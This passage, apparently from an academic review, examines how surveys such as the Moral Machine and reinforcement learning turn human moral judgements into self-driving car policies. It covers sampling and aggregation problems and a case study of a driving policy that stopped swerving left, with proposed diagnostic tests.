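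Observers are not necessarily a neutral standard either. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank and colleagues, 2019) reported seven studies with more than ten thousand decisions and found that asking people to think as observers did not always remove bias. People sacrificed the passenger instead of the pedestrian more often when they had less time, and deliberation moved them towards saving more lives. If many Moral Machine visitors clicked quickly, as people tend to do in online quizzes, part of their preference for sparing pedestrians could be a first reaction that would weaken with thought.

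In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019) used virtual reality to make the roles more vivid. Their 184 participants watched accidents from the viewpoint of a passenger, a pedestrian or a bystander, and chose the more acceptable outcome. In one scenario, the car had to endanger either its two occupants or two pedestrians.

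The type of obstacle mattered more than the viewer's role. The predicted share of participants who preferred to endanger the car's occupants was 99% when the car could swerve into a parked van and 53% when it would go over a cliff. Role made a clear difference only in the cliff scenario, where passengers were less willing than pedestrians or observers to let the car go over the edge. Participants may have thought that the occupants could survive hitting a van. The Moral Machine removes that doubt by using skulls to show who would die, but these results show how much the obstacle can matter when people are free to imagine the outcome.

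Kallioinen and colleagues then showed simplified animations to 368 people online. A car could stay on course and hit between one and four pedestrians, or swerve into a freight train and endanger its occupant. For self-driving cars, people in different roles mostly agreed that the car should protect its occupant when the choice was between one occupant and one pedestrian, and minimise harm otherwise. This conflicts with the experiments by Mayer and colleagues, in which people preferred to spare the single pedestrian. One possible reason is that protecting the occupant here also meant staying on course, so people who disliked making the car swerve would have chosen the same option.

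In other virtual-reality studies, participants steer the car themselves. Faulhaber and colleagues (2019) found that drivers tended to endanger fewer people, even when this meant sacrificing their own lives. According to Mayer and colleagues, drivers became more willing to sacrifice themselves as the number of people they could save rose from one to five, but not as it rose further. Kallioinen and colleagues also mention an experiment by Luzuriaga, Heras and Kunze in which people either programmed a self-driving car or drove in a simulator. Those who programmed the car were more willing to endanger its occupants to save pedestrians.

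A simulator shows what people do under pressure, although nobody's life is at risk. The driver's choice is not necessarily the better guide for a car, because a driver has seconds to react and is personally in danger, while the people who set a car's policy have time to think and are deciding for everyone. The evidence on perspective shows that a preference can be repeatable within one role and disappear in another, so a retest that keeps people in the same role would miss the change.

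### Showing people what a model inferred

Retests cannot show whether people approve of the preferences they repeat. Someone who chose to save the women in Bigman and Gray's forced choice could do so in every retest and still object to a car that did the same. To endorse the preference, they would also have to judge that the machine should act on it.

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) let people inspect and correct a model's inferences. They ran one experiment on moral dilemmas with 450 people and another on films with 449. The dilemmas came from everyday life rather than car accidents, and participants chose the action that was "more ethical or understandable".

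Before the experiment, a language model wrote reasons for choosing each option in many dilemmas and condensed them into ten named dimensions, such as moral integrity, social harmony and privacy. The researchers then located each dimension in their preference model's numerical representation, so they could translate a weight into a phrase that participants could understand, and a correction back into a weight.

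Each participant made 20 choices. In two of the three versions of the experiment, the software displayed three inferences for each choice. One of these versions let people keep or remove each inference, and the other let them change it on a five-level scale. Participants could not add a dimension missing from the list, or say that one dimension mattered only in combination with another.

The model combined the choices and the corrections by finding the weights $\theta$ that minimise

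$$-\log L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta-\bar\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $L(\theta)$ is the probability of the participant's choices under a Bradley–Terry model, and $\bar\theta$ contains the weights that the participant's corrections imply. The middle term keeps the weights small. The last term pulls them towards $\bar\theta$, and $\mu$ sets how strong that pull is. If $\mu$ is zero, the model learns from the choices alone.

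Even without corrections, using the named dimensions instead of the same number of random ones raised the accuracy of predictions for moral-dilemma choices left out of training by 8.1 percentage points. The table shows what the corrections added. Participants compared two profiles of themselves, one based on their choices alone and one that also used their corrections, and rated a prediction from each model. Positive numbers favour the corrected model.

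| Experiment | Form of correction | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Preference for the profile | Difference in prediction ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | Keep or remove | +4.5 | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Moral dilemmas | Five levels | +2.3 | +0.64 | +0.81 |
| Films | Keep or remove | −0.7 | +1.07 | +0.70 |
| Films | Five levels | +2.6 | +1.37 | +0.52 |

On moral dilemmas, corrections improved both accuracy and endorsement, and helped most when the model had seen only a few choices. With films, people who could keep or remove inferences clearly preferred their corrected profile, but its predictions were no more accurate. People can therefore endorse a description of themselves that does not predict their choices any better. The comparison is imperfect because Wojtowicz and colleagues chose the model's settings for the accuracy test afterwards, while participants judged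 profiles made with the original settings.

When people endorse a model that predicts their choices less accurately, the mismatch does not show whether endorsement or accuracy is the better guide. If a model of someone's choices includes a bias that the person rejects, removing the bias should make the model's predictions less accurate. For a car's policy, that correction may be an improvement. With films, though, people may have liked a profile because it repeated what they had just told the software. In the five-level version, the software also preselected a level, so people may have stayed close to it, as Moral Machine users may have done with the sliders.

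People may also endorse a choice because it sounds respectable. Mayer and colleagues checked for this social desirability bias with 1,380 people who imagined being a single pedestrian in front of a car with five passengers. Of those asked directly, 41.0% said that the car should save them by sacrificing the five passengers. Other participants saw this statement alongside one about their birth month, and said only whether exactly one of the two was true for them.

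Nobody could work out an individual's view from this answer. But because 15.8% of Germans are born in November or December, the birthday acts like a known rate of random reversal. With $\varepsilon = 0.158$, the researchers could solve the equation for recorded answers given earlier:

$$p = \frac{p' - \varepsilon}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

The indirect method gave an estimate of 40.1%, almost the same as the direct question. People were apparently sincere when they said they would sacrifice themselves for five others, at least as an answer to a hypothetical question. They may still misreport other moral preferences. Mayer and colleagues cite a survey from early in the COVID-19 pandemic in which 94.5% of people claimed to wash their hands properly when asked directly, but the indirect estimate was only 78.1%. People might similarly deny favouring executives over homeless people because it sounds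 bad, even if they would choose that way in private.

People can also agree that a profile is accurate without wanting a machine to follow it. Some participants interviewed by Keswani and colleagues confused describing their own strategy with recommending a policy. Wojtowicz and colleagues asked whether the profiles and predictions fitted the participants, not whether a machine should apply them to other people.

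Whether people endorse the pedestrian preference would depend heavily on how it is worded. Many people might accept the statement "you care slightly more about pedestrians than about passengers", but a trained policy would turn this into a rule of sacrificing the passengers in every tie. To find out whether people endorse that rule, researchers would have to describe it in those terms, offer a random draw as an alternative, and ask again after respondents had imagined themselves in the car.

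## Who answered and how their answers are combined

Survey respondents may consistently express and endorse a preference that the rest of the public does not share. A policy trained on their answers then applies that group's priorities to everyone. The same answers can also produce a policy that favours pedestrians or one that favours passengers, depending on how the developer combines them.

### Who visited the Moral Machine

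The Moral Machine's respondents selected themselves by visiting the website. Four months after the launch, the researchers added an optional survey about age, gender, income, education, politics and religion. Awad and colleagues analysed the answers of 492,921 users who completed it. Of these users, about 70% were men and 28% were women. Most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college.

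People who fill in an optional survey may differ from those who skip it, so Awad and colleagues compared the nine effects in all the data, in each user's first complete session, and in the sessions that ended with the survey. The effects had the same direction and similar sizes in all three. Survey takers seem to have judged the dilemmas much as other visitors did, but the comparison did not include people who never visited the site.

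In their supplementary material, Awad and colleagues defend the sample as close to the "population of interest", which they describe as internet users who are keen on technology, have probably formed an opinion about self-driving cars and are likely to be the first to use them. They also consider it less biased than most samples in psychology and behavioural economics. They add that recruiting representative samples in hundreds of countries would have been extremely difficult.

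The argument about early users is weakest for the choice between passengers and pedestrians. The cars will also affect pedestrians who would never buy one, including children and many elderly people, and a sample of likely passengers leaves out many of them. Visitors answered as outside observers, though, so their interest in owning such a car may have had little influence. Awad and colleagues themselves warn policymakers not to treat the data as the final word on what societies prefer.

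They also point out that answers vary between countries in plausible ways. The closer a country is to the United States culturally, the more its visitors answer like Americans, with a correlation of 0.49. Visitors from countries with more economic inequality treat executives and homeless people more unequally. These patterns suggest the answers reflect real attitudes, but none of the country characteristics Awad and colleagues highlight predicts how visitors choose between passengers and pedestrians.

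### Re-weighting the American answers

Post-stratification adjusts a sample by giving more weight to people from groups that it under-represents. Awad and colleagues tried this with the American respondents who had taken the survey. They sorted them into cells by age (six levels), gender (two), income (five) and education (five), which makes 300 cells. The American Community Survey, a large survey by the US Census Bureau, supplied each cell's share of the population. An answer from cell $c$ then gets the weight

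$$w_c = \frac{\text{share of the population in cell } c}{\text{share of the respondents in cell } c}$$

Suppose one cell of young men contains 3% of the respondents and 0.5% of the population. Their answers get a weight of one sixth. If a cell of older women contains 0.05% of the respondents and 1% of the population, their answers get a weight of 20, so each of these women counts as much as 120 of the young men.

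The Moral Machine had respondents in 280 of the 300 cells. Awad and colleagues dropped the other 20, which contain less than 4% of the people in the census data.

Re-weighting hardly changed the five strongest effects and left their order the same. It also made little difference to the weaker effects, except the preference for pedestrians. Awad and colleagues show this change in a chart but don't give a number for it. According to the caption, the direction and order of all effects are unaffected except for the relation to the vehicle. This exception could mean that the preference reversed, so that a representative sample of Americans would favour passengers, or only that it moved to a different place in the ranking.

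A small change in an average effect could change its rank. In the worldwide data, the effect for sparing pedestrians is 0.10, between 0.06 for staying on course and 0.12 for sparing women. Suppose the pedestrian effect is 0.14 among people under 35 and 0.02 among older people. A sample in which 70% are under 35 gives an average of 0.10, and a population in which 35% are under 35 gives 0.06. The average falls by about 40% even though both age groups favour pedestrians.

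When Awad and colleagues split the worldwide respondents by each of the six characteristics separately, for example into older and younger people, every group favoured pedestrians, which makes a full reversal less likely. A reversal among Americans remains possible, however, because re-weighting can give great influence to rare combinations of characteristics, such as older women with low incomes and little education, which these splits did not examine.

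Some of the change may also be due to chance. Large weights make the result depend on a few people, and the pedestrian estimate uses fewer answers than most of the others because it leaves out every dilemma with a traffic signal. If the change is not due to chance, groups of Americans must differ in how much they favour pedestrians, because re-weighting cannot change an effect that is the same in every cell. Either way, the pedestrian preference is the least secure of the nine for a developer who wants to represent Americans.

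### Similar effects in three clusters of countries

This exception seems to conflict with the finding that the preference for sparing pedestrians was about equally strong in all three clusters of countries. By contrast, the preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The preference for sparing humans over pets was much weaker in the Southern cluster, which combines Latin America with France and some territories under French influence. The third cluster, the Western one, contains North America and many European countries.

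Both findings can be true. The clusters are based on the people in each country who visited the website. If it attracted mainly young, educated men everywhere, their preferences could be similar across countries but differ from those of their compatriots. Awad and colleagues re-weighted only the American answers and note that each of the other 129 countries would need the same work.

The estimates for small countries are also imprecise. The smallest country in the analysis had 101 respondents. If each completed one session, and a third of the dilemmas set passengers against pedestrians without a signal, the country would supply about 440 relevant answers. The margin of error would be about 0.09 in either direction, nearly as large as the worldwide effect. Before comparing the clusters, Awad and colleagues divided each effect by its spread across countries. Chance errors widen this spread,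 so they can make real differences between clusters look smaller, especially for an effect that truly varies little between countries.

### What re-weighting cannot repair

Post-stratification assumes that the people in a cell who took part resemble those who did not, which Awad and colleagues call a strong assumption. A 70-year-old woman who plays an online game about fatal accidents may think differently from other women of the same age, income and education. If her answers get a weight of 20, they also represent women who were never asked. The cells also leave out characteristics that may matter more for this choice, such as whether people drive, walk to work or have small children.

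Combining countries also requires deciding how much each should count. The best-represented country in the cluster analysis had 448,125 respondents, over 4,400 times as many as the least-represented. Awad and colleagues describe three ways to weight countries, and they regard each as justifiable but open to criticism. Weighting by visitors gives the most influence to countries where the website was popular, such as the United States, Russia and Germany. Equal weights would make Luxembourg count as much as China. Weighting by population would give China and India the most influence.

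The choice of weights can decide which group a policy favours. Suppose the pedestrian effect is +0.15 in one country and −0.05 in another, which has five times the population but a tenth of the visitors. The combined effect is +0.13 if the developer weights the countries by visitors, +0.05 if the developer weights them equally and −0.02 if the developer weights them by population.

### When the average contradicts the majority

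Even with a perfectly representative sample, a developer has to turn the answers of people who disagree into one policy. Suppose 40% of respondents always spare the pedestrians. The other 60% prefer to spare the passengers, but only as a tie-breaker when nothing else separates the groups, which happens in a tenth of the dilemmas. In the remaining dilemmas they decide by other features, which favour each side equally often. The average effect of being on foot is then

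$$0.40 \times 1 + 0.60 \times (-0.10) = +0.34$$

The answers split 67 to 33 in favour of pedestrians, which looks like a fairly strong preference, although 60% of the respondents would save the passengers if everything else were equal. The AMCE has the opposite sign to the majority's preference because the preference between pedestrians and passengers determines all of the minority's answers but only a tenth of the majority's.

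A model trained on these answers makes the same error. Suppose that one group is larger in the other nine tenths of the dilemmas, the pedestrians as often as the passengers, and that the 60% always save the larger group. A Bradley–Terry model with one weight for being on foot and one for being the larger group gives being on foot a weight of about 1.3. It predicts that 78% of respondents would spare the pedestrians in a tie, but only 40% would. A policy based on this model sacrifices the passengers in every tie, although most respondents would save them.

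The published effect could have arisen in this way, since the result would be +0.10 if 18% of visitors always spared the pedestrians and 82% used a preference for passengers as a tie-breaker in a tenth of cases. The AMCE alone cannot rule this out, but the answers of Mayer and colleagues' observers and the Moral Machine's own sliders make it unlikely, because neither points to a majority for passengers. The dilemmas between similar groups that Awad and colleagues added later would be a better test, because they come close to ties.

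Political scientists have argued about this property of the AMCE because they often use conjoint experiments to study elections. In *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) object that researchers frequently read the AMCE as the majority's preference, when the majority may prefer the opposite. Imai's (2020) slides on the dispute, *Conjoint Controversy*, include an example with five voters who rank four candidates.

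| Rank | Three voters | Two voters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | male Republican | female Democrat |
| 2 | female Republican | female Republican |
| 3 | male Democrat | male Democrat |
| 4 | female Democrat | male Republican |

When a man and a woman of the same party run against each other, three of the five voters choose the man. But if every candidate runs against every other, the women receive 16 of the 30 votes, so the AMCE favours women. This happens because gender affects more of the votes cast by the two voters who prefer women. They put gender first, while the other three put party first and use gender only to break ties.

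Defenders of the AMCE accept the arithmetic but argue that the measure is still informative. It shows how much an attribute changes a candidate's expected share of the vote, which is what most election researchers want to know, so it has to reflect how strongly people care as well as which side they prefer. The share of voters who prefer an attribute can be misleading. For example, most voters are right-handed and might choose a right-handed candidate if all else were equal, but this preference would hardly affect a real election. Estimating that share would also require many more answers from each person than a typical conjoint experiment collects.

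This is a good defence for elections, where candidates differ in many ways at once. A car's policy is different because it applies the pedestrian weight on its own whenever the groups are otherwise equal. If the developer wants to follow the majority in those cases, the AMCE is the wrong number. A developer could side with an intense minority on the ground that the majority has less to lose, but would need evidence beyond these choices, which show only that the 40% put pedestrians ahead of everything else in the survey. The choices do not show that the issue matters more to the 40% than to the other 60%.

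### How averaging treats a minority

Noothigattu and colleagues combined voters' answers by averaging the weights fitted to each voter. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine how this averaging affects a minority. They imagine a population of two groups, with all members of a group sharing the same weights. Both groups' weight vectors have the same length, so nobody gains influence by having larger weights.

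The weights of each group point in a direction, and the angle $\varphi$ between the two directions measures the disagreement. If differences between the options are equally likely to point in any direction, the groups disagree in a share $\varphi/\pi$ of dilemmas. The average of the weights lies between the two directions, closer to the majority's. For a minority that makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population, this gives

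$$\text{share of disputes the minority wins} = \frac{1}{\varphi}\arctan\frac{\alpha \sin\varphi}{(1-\alpha)+\alpha\cos\varphi}$$

The table applies the formula to minorities of different sizes.

| Dilemmas on which the groups agree | Minority of 20% | Minority of 30% | Minority of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | wins 18% | wins 28% | wins 39% |
| 50% | wins 16% | wins 26% | wins 37% |
| 17% | wins 6% | wins 13% | wins 26% |

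The minority always wins less than its share of the population, and the gap widens as the groups' views move apart.

The same thing happens in the tie-breaker example, even though the minority wins every tie. The two camps disagree in 55% of the dilemmas, which are the ties and the cases where the passengers are the larger group. When the passengers are the larger group, the policy saves them, so the 40% minority wins only 18% of the disputes. Averaging can therefore give a minority too little influence overall and still let it decide one priority.

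Feffer and colleagues also consider people who misreport their preferences to influence the result. If the minority asks for more protection for pedestrians, the majority can exaggerate its preference for passengers until the average matches what it really wants. The majority can do this whatever the minority reports, because it is larger. Sometimes the two sides keep adjusting their reports and never settle. In any stable outcome, where neither side gains by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. With a minority of 40%, a stable outcome exists if the groups agree on more than about 23% of dilemmas.

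Moral Machine visitors had little reason to answer strategically, since nobody had told them their clicks would control a car. The incentive would be stronger if a regulator had announced that it would base a rule on the survey. But Feffer and colleagues assume that people report their weights directly, and it would be harder to exaggerate those weights through a series of choices between two pictures.

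Taking the median of each weight instead of the average ensures that no single person can gain by lying, but in the two-group model the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Random dictatorship draws one person at random and follows that person's preferences. It gives a 40% minority its way in 40% of disputes on average, and nobody has a reason to lie. Feffer and colleagues cite economists who find it unattractive because it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn.

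### Individuals and countries as voters

Two studies from 2026 apply ideas from voting theory to weights fitted to real answers. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) treat individuals as voters and fit a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers. They measure a person's welfare by how well a policy's choices fit that person's weights, compared with coin tosses. A policy harms someone, in this sense, if coin tosses would fit that person's weights better.

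Developers often train one model on all the answers, ignoring who gave each one. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, if the training dilemmas match those the model later faces, this has the same average effect on each person's welfare as picking a respondent at random for each dilemma and copying their choice. Minorities therefore keep some influence. The result holds for a model that chooses each option with the probability it predicts, so minorities lose this protection if a car always takes the higher-scoring option.

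They also show how a developer can limit harm by looking for the policy with the highest total welfare among those that keep everyone's welfare at or above a chosen floor. Mathematically, this gives extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below the floor. In a test on preferences about chatbot answers, policies without a floor harmed some people. A floor prevented losses beyond the chosen limit, but raising the floor lowered average welfare.

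In the Moral Machine data, people often disagreed about whether a factor should count for or against saving someone. People who chose between kidney patients mostly agreed on that but differed in how much weight they gave each factor. So random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one person picked at random, lost 42% of the highest achievable welfare in the Moral Machine data and 16% in the kidney data.

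The Moral Machine weights are not very reliable, however. On choices left out of training, the models of individual Moral Machine users predicted 60% correctly, compared with 88% for the kidney models. The Moral Machine models had an average log loss, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, of 1.005. A model that gave every option a 50% chance would have done better, at 0.693. Some of the apparent disagreement is therefore probably noise. Wojtowicz and colleagues also included only people who gave 100 to 500 answers, far more than the typical visitor. The 20 features in the Moral Machine models describe only the characters, so the analysis does not measure disagreement about passengers versus pedestrians.

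*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* treats 137 countries as voters and examines which policies a society should accept at all. A majority rule accepts every policy that at least half of the voters approve. A veto rule protects minorities by letting a tenth of the voters block a policy if they all disapprove of it and all prefer the same 90% or more of the candidate policies to it.

The researchers compared the rules in 120 simulated elections, each with 100 randomly generated candidate policies. In 60 elections the voters were the Moral Machine countries, and in the other 60 they were people who had stated how much different features of kidney patients mattered to them. The majority rule accepted a policy that a minority could have blocked under the veto rule in 37 of the kidney elections and none of the Moral Machine elections. The veto rule on its own accepted policies without majority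 support in all 120 elections. A combined rule, which compares the size of the blocking group with the number of voters who approve the policy, avoided both failures.

In every election, there was at least one policy that all 137 Moral Machine countries approved. This is weak evidence of agreement between people, because each country's weights already combine its visitors' answers. If 40% of visitors in every country held the same view, it might still not get a single country's vote.

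Unanimous approval is also weak evidence that countries approve of putting pedestrians first. In half of the elections, a country approved a policy if it matched the country's choice in more than half of the dilemmas on which the country had a strong opinion. Each policy had 24 weights, and a single weight with the wrong sign would rarely change whether a country approved. To test support for putting pedestrians first, researchers would have to offer countries pairs of policies that differ only in the pedestrian weight.

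## What reinforcement learning adds to the preferences it is given

After a developer has decided whose answers count and how to combine them, the car still needs a policy that acts on the result. Developers often train such policies by reinforcement learning. The software tries actions in many situations, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more. If the reward comes from a model of human comparisons, the policy can end up with priorities that the humans never expressed. It can also correctly learn an uncomfortable human preference. It can be hard to tell which has happened, as with the Ethical Decision Head, the driving policy that Mbrice and colleagues trained with two raters.

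### How the Ethical Decision Head works

The Ethical Decision Head takes over from a car's normal driving software when braking can no longer prevent a collision. It can stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. Its input is 40 numbers, including the car's speed, its position in the lane, the number of passengers, and the number of pedestrians in each of the three directions.

Mbrice and colleagues wrote 200 scenarios from a codebook, using 160 for training and 40 for testing. In each scenario, the codebook's "utilitarian" answer is the action that hits the fewest pedestrians. That answer is to swerve left in 100 scenarios, stay on course in 60 and swerve right in 40.

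Separately, two college students who had never studied ethical theory compared pairs of simulated outcomes and said which was more ethically appropriate. A Bradley–Terry reward model learned from their comparisons to score any action in any scenario. The policy's total reward is

$$R = 0.3\,R_{\text{base}} + 0.7\,R_{\text{learned}}$$

where $R_{\text{base}}$ comes from fixed safety rules and $R_{\text{learned}}$ is the reward model's score. Before adding the two, the software rescales the learned scores to a standard deviation of 1 and cuts them off at 3 in either direction. Two actions can therefore differ by up to 6 in their learned scores, or 4.2 in the total. The base reward would have to differ by 14 to cancel this out.

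Rescaling the reward model's scores makes artefacts more dangerous because it widens small gaps between scores, which are a sign of weak evidence. A reward model that had learned almost nothing could then influence the policy as much as one that had learned a strong preference from people's choices.

### The case for a faithfully learned preference

After two million training decisions with the raters' feedback, the policy chose the utilitarian answer in 17 of the 40 test cases (42.5%). When the researchers instead trained the policy directly on the environment's reward, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%.

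Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction, and that the policy learned this faithfully. They point out that the policy can learn the utilitarian answers from its 40 inputs, since it did so without the raters. The training software also worked with human feedback in a control experiment, where the "Kantian" answer was to stay on course in all 200 scenarios. The content of the feedback is therefore the most likely explanation for what the policy learned.

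Psychologists have also documented omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. Raters with this bias would prefer a car that stays on course to one that steers into a smaller group. On this reading, the low score reflects a difference between what the codebook's theory prescribes and what the two raters approve of, rather than a failure of training. The researchers acknowledge that two raters cannot speak for the public, but they claim only that the training passed on whatever these raters preferred.

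### A policy that never swerves left

The policy's choices do not fit this explanation well. Across all 200 scenarios, it did swerve right but never swerved left, although left was the correct answer in half of them. Neither self-sacrifice nor omission bias would explain why it treated the two directions differently.

If the 40 test cases have the same mix of answers as the full set, 20 call for a left swerve, 12 for staying on course and 8 for a right swerve. The policy got all 20 left-swerve cases wrong, so its 17 correct answers came from the other 20. Its accuracy on those was 85%, not far below the 90.3% it reached without the raters. Only 12 cases call for staying on course, so at least five of the 17 correct answers must have been right swerves. An omission bias strong enough to eliminate every left swerve should have eliminated most of the right swerves too.

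The researchers also report that the policy departed from casualty minimisation in about half of the scenarios, and half of all scenarios call for a left swerve. A simpler description is that the policy learned to minimise pedestrian casualties with two of its actions and stopped using the third, the left swerve.

If so, the score of 42.5% depends heavily on which action the policy happened to lose.

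| Action the policy never takes | Highest possible accuracy | Accuracy if it gets 85% of the other cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve left | 50% | 42.5% |
| Stay on course | 70% | 59.5% |
| Swerve right | 80% | 68% |

A policy that ignored its input and always swerved left would match half of all the labels, more than the 42.5% the trained policy matched in the test. But with only 40 test cases, the margin of error runs from about 29% to 58%, too wide to tell which policy is better. The imbalance in the labels means that losing the left swerve lowers the match rate more, but it probably didn't cause the loss, because a policy that had learned the imbalance would swerve left too often.

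The raters may have disliked left swerves because, in countries that drive on the right, swerving left can take the car into oncoming traffic. Mbrice and colleagues don't suggest this explanation. If it is correct, the policy did learn a real preference, but one about road safety rather than sacrifice.

### What the "utilitarian" label counts

A utilitarian would normally count everyone who dies, but the label counts only pedestrians, even though the policy's inputs include the number of passengers. A policy that matched the label perfectly would sacrifice five passengers to spare one pedestrian. In the Moral Machine data, however, the number of lives has a much larger effect than being on foot. The researchers wrote the benchmark's much stronger priority for pedestrians into the codebook rather than deriving it from human choices.

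The label also makes self-sacrifice a puzzling explanation for the low score, because a car that sacrifices its passengers to spare pedestrians hits fewer pedestrians and is scored as correct. A wrong answer always means that the car hit more pedestrians than necessary, except where two actions hit equally few. Raters who admired self-sacrifice would therefore normally have moved the policy towards the label. Omission bias could still move it away, but would not explain the right swerves.

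### How training can lose an action

Here, action collapse means that a policy stops choosing one of its options altogether, which can happen even if that option is the best one. *Imitate Optimal Policy* (2025) uses the same term for a different phenomenon, a geometric pattern in the last layer of a policy network.

Mbrice and colleagues trained their policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that limits how far each update can move the policy. With their settings, PPO stops pushing an action's probability up once it has risen by a fifth. In one update, a probability of 60% can rise to 72%, but a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%.

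*Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) shows how this can trap a policy. In its example, which uses the same limit, three actions earn rewards of 1, 0.5 and −50. The policy initially chooses them with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%. It tries the second action most often, and because the reward is positive, each try makes that action more likely and the others less likely. The best action's expected probability falls to 17.6% after one update and to about 0.1% after six. In experiments with random starting points, about 30% of runs got stuck on an inferior action.

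Wang and colleagues note that when there are only a few actions, developers can reduce this risk by giving each one an equal starting probability. The Ethical Decision Head's software also gives the policy a small bonus for varied choices. PPO alone is therefore a doubtful explanation for why the policy stopped swerving left. PPO combined with a reward model that scored left swerves too low would be a more plausible one. Once the probability of swerving left has fallen to one in a million, a batch of 2,048 decisions will almost certainly contain no left swerves, so the policy cannot learn from it that swerving left would earn a high reward.

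The reward model, a neural network with 45 inputs, learned from little data. The software updated it with 32 comparisons every 50 iterations. If an iteration is one batch of 2,048 decisions, that makes about 20 updates and at most about 640 different comparisons. The policy, meanwhile, was trained over two million decisions to choose actions the reward model scored highly.

Choosing the action with the highest score also favours actions that the reward model overrates. Suppose three actions are equally good, and the reward model's score for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three scores will on average be 0.85 too high. The policy can therefore learn to repeat a mistake consistently, even though the raters never made it.

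In a figure caption, Mbrice and colleagues describe the reward model as overfitting to "human preference noise". This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the self-sacrifice is not an artefact of model failure, since a model that has fitted noise has not faithfully learned a preference. The figure shows the learned reward levelling off while the policy's performance by the codebook's standard keeps falling. Overfitting would produce this pattern, but a policy that faithfully followed raters who disagreed with the codebook would also get worse by that standard.

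The two comparison experiments do not settle the question either. In the Kantian control, a policy that always stayed on course would get a perfect score, so the control cannot detect action collapse. Training without human feedback removed both the raters and the reward model, so the improvement could be due to either. The 90.3% is not directly comparable with the 42.5%, because it is the highest point on a training curve and no whole number of correct answers out of 40 gives that percentage.

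The word "never" may also exaggerate the collapse, because the policy always takes its most probable action in the test. If it gave a probability of 35% to staying on course, 33% to swerving right and 32% to swerving left, it would still never swerve left in the test.

### Tests that would decide between the explanations

The easiest check, which needs no new training, is to count how often the two raters preferred a left swerve, a right swerve and staying on course when the pedestrian casualties were the same. If the raters treated left and right alike, the difference arose later. The researchers could also test the reward model on comparisons held out of its training. If it predicted the raters' answers no better than chance, it had not learned their preferences, regardless of how the policy behaved.

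**Mirrored scenarios**

Engineers often don't know a program's correct output, but they know how the output should change when the input changes. For example, a program that recognises a cat should still recognise it when the picture is rotated. Metamorphic testing checks such relations, and *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel et al., 2025) adapts it to learned policies.

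Researchers extracted rules from a policy's behaviour, such as when it changes to the left lane. They then generated related rules, for instance by swapping left and right or by applying a rule about one nearby vehicle to another, and forced the policy to follow them. If the policy then earned more reward, it had failed to apply what it had learned to a similar situation. Across five simulated driving tasks, between 5% and 16% of the rule sets revealed such a weakness. Policies trained for twice as long improved, but they still earned less than the original policies did with the best combination of rules. In three of the five tasks, random rules revealed more weaknesses than the related rules did, so such policies also have problems other than failing to generalise between similar situations.

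To test the Ethical Decision Head, testers would mirror each scenario, swapping the pedestrians on the left with those on the right and reversing the lanes and the direction of traffic. The mirrored set would have 100 scenarios that call for a right swerve and 40 that call for a left one. If the policy simply no longer swerves left, its accuracy should rise from 42.5% to about 68%, the figure in the last row of the earlier table. If it has learned a moral preference that doesn't depend on direction, its accuracy should stay about the same. Accuracy would also stay the same if the policy had learned to avoid oncoming traffic, but it would then swerve left instead of right.

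A matched-pair test needs two passengers and two pedestrians, so that the number of lives cannot affect the choice. In some versions the pedestrians are straight ahead and a wall is to one side, and in others these positions are swapped. Hitting the wall kills the passengers. The third direction always leads into a larger crowd, so no sensible policy chooses it.

| Explanation | Pedestrians ahead, wall on right | Wall ahead, pedestrians on right | Pedestrians ahead, wall on left | Wall ahead, pedestrians on left |
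|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority for pedestrians | right | straight | left | straight |
| Priority for passengers | straight | right | straight | left |
| Omission bias | straight | straight | straight | straight |
| Priority for pedestrians, left swerve lost | right | straight | straight | straight |

The test needs all four versions. If a tester used only the two with a left swerve, a collapsed policy would look the same as one with omission bias, because both always go straight. Using only the versions with the pedestrians ahead would confuse omission bias with a priority for passengers. The scenarios would also have to specify how many passengers each manoeuvre kills, which the codebook's label does not include.

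*Gimitest* (2026) describes a tool for testing learned policies and uses it to look for situations that a policy handles correctly even though it fails in an easier version. In a simulation where the policy has to balance a pole on a cart, it found more than 100 such failures by starting the pole closer to upright. A tester of the Ethical Decision Head could gradually remove the pedestrians on the left until nobody was there. If the policy still drove into a group straight ahead, that choice would be hard to defend under any moral theory. The tool also records how often a policy takes each action. Recording this during training would show when the policy stopped swerving left, and whether that happened before or after the reward model had learned much from the raters.

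The researchers could test the reward model with an irrelevant feature by giving every scenario a random car colour, hiding it from the raters, and training the model again. The colour should have almost no effect on the scores. The reward model is a neural network, so it has no single weight for colour, but testers can change only the colour and see how the scores change. *DynaCF* (2026) describes a similar procedure for reward models that judge chatbot answers. It changes only surface properties, such as formatting or tone, then measures how much the gap between two answers' scores changes and whether the preferred answer flips.

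This test also provides a scale for judging the other effects. Suppose the researchers add ten meaningless features, and their effects on the score range from −0.3 to 0.3. An effect of 0.2 for being on foot would then be no larger than chance alone produces, while an effect of 2.0 would need another explanation. But a random colour is unrelated to everything else in the scenarios, so a reward model can pass this test and still confuse correlated features, as the robot did when it learned the position of the spoon.

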